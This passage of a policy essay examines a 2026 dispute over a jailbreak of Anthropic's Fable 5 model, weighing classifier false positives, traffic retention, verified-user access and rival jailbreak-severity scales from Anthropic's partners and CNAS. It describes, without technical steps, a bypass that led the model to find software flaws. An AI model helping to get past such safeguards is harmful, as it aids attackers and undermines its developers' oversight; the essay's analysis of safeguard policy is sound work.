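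The drawback is clearer. Anthropic says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many. Even a small increase can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests use the technique. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 99 attacks and interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests. The people affected would get an answer from a weaker model, which is better than a refusal but not what they paid for.

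Anthropic already had other layers in place. It trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and at launch it began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Anthropic admitted that this policy hurt its relations with customers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026), it presented Fable 5.1 as a response to complaints that included data retention and safeguards.

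The main alternative to full access or none was to require verified identity for some uses. CNAS lists this as one possible response to a serious jailbreak. Anthropic plans something similar for high-risk security work, which it expects to keep blocking on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good users. If such a system had existed in June, Anthropic could have withdrawn only the security functions from unverified users while it investigated, and left Fable 5 available for uses such as writing reports or debugging spreadsheets.

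### Two ways to score a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the industry needs a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that they modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. CNAS had proposed its own four criteria four days earlier, and they overlap with the four in the partners' draft.

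| Anthropic and partners | CNAS | The bypass in Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether it is already available | None, according to Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth: how many offensive tasks it works on | Universality: one prompt, many in one domain, or several domains | Several flaws, but apparently one kind of task |
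| Ease of weaponization: the effort and skill needed to turn it into an attack | Partly under diffusion, which includes how many people can reproduce it | Little prompting skill, it seems; one exploit demonstration |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Diffusion: how many people can obtain it | Known to a few companies at first; Anthropic then described the general idea in public |
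| No equivalent | Depth: one turn, several turns or long tasks as an agent | Not public |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one reply may give an attacker a paragraph of advice, while one that lasts through a long task could let the model carry out much of an attack itself. CNAS also counts a jailbreak as broader if it works in several domains, such as hacking and biology, whereas Anthropic's draft deals only with cybersecurity.

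Anthropic's draft has the more exact procedure. An assessor scores each of the four criteria and adds the scores to get a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can then raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it, which sensibly guards against developers who want to play down a finding.

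However, a bypass that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass gets that rating, even though it seems to have been easy to use and fairly easy to guess. If an assessor decided that Fable 5 had saved an expert some time compared with other models, capability gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count. The rating therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5 with other models.

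CNAS gives no formula, but its criteria also suggest a low rating because the bypass was narrow and unlocked abilities that people could already get elsewhere, though the unknown depth leaves some doubt. CNAS wants the response to match the risk, and its range runs from mild responses, such as patching the jailbreak, to cutting off public access. If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier was proportionate by that standard and the suspension wasn't.

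A further weakness of measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is that, as SecurityBrief UK puts it, the same behaviour can get a different rating depending on timing. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

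That is fair for a single old flaw but works less well if the existing tools are other companies' new models. If five developers each release a model slightly better at hacking than the last, a jailbreak of each one adds only a little to what attackers can already do. None gets a high score for capability gain, yet by the fifth release attackers have gained a great deal. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a stated date, would show the total increase. Assessors could report this alongside the gain over existing tools.

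The shared framework was still unfinished at the end of the year. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria, but it isn't clear whether the proposal grew out of Anthropic's draft. No government appears to have adopted either version by early December 2026.

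### Why the warning in advance settled so little

Anthropic had said before the dispute that narrow jailbreaks would probably turn up. Three days later one did, and Anthropic described it as milder than many it had expected. The correct prediction still didn't persuade the government to leave the model online, because it didn't show that successful attacks were tolerable.

Even agreement on the technical facts might not have ended the dispute. Two people can agree that a bypass finds only minor flaws and still disagree about how much risk to accept that a variation will find serious ones. They may also value the benefits differently. Anthropic stressed that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model and that defenders do similar work every day. Officials responsible for national security would naturally worry more about the worst user than the average one.

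Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. This is persuasive, since the UK institute has eventually broken every system it tested, but only against a rule that treats all narrow jailbreaks alike. A jailbreak that only produces a convincing phishing email is as narrow as one that only finds an unknown flaw in banking software, but their consequences are very different. Anthropic's own framework accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating for a single severe output.

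A developer and a regulator could agree before release on how to respond to a bypass, alongside the coverage claim. For example, the developer would have a month to fix a bypass that gives no more help than existing models, but a day to limit access to verified users if the bypass lets people find serious unknown flaws. They would also have to decide who runs the comparison and what happens to the model in the meantime. The agreement would limit the government's freedom to react to unforeseen events, so it would need an emergency exception. Officials who used the exception would have to explain why the agreed response wasn't enough.

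Anthropic's clearest commitment so far is to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also set up a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks, and promised US agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards. The UK institute, whose results were the most informative evidence before Fable 5's release, may have a smaller role. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that the institute did not get to evaluate before release.

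*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but decided not to release it publicly. Customers who build products on such a model therefore can't check which failures would lead the government to take it away, even though they can read what its safeguards cover.
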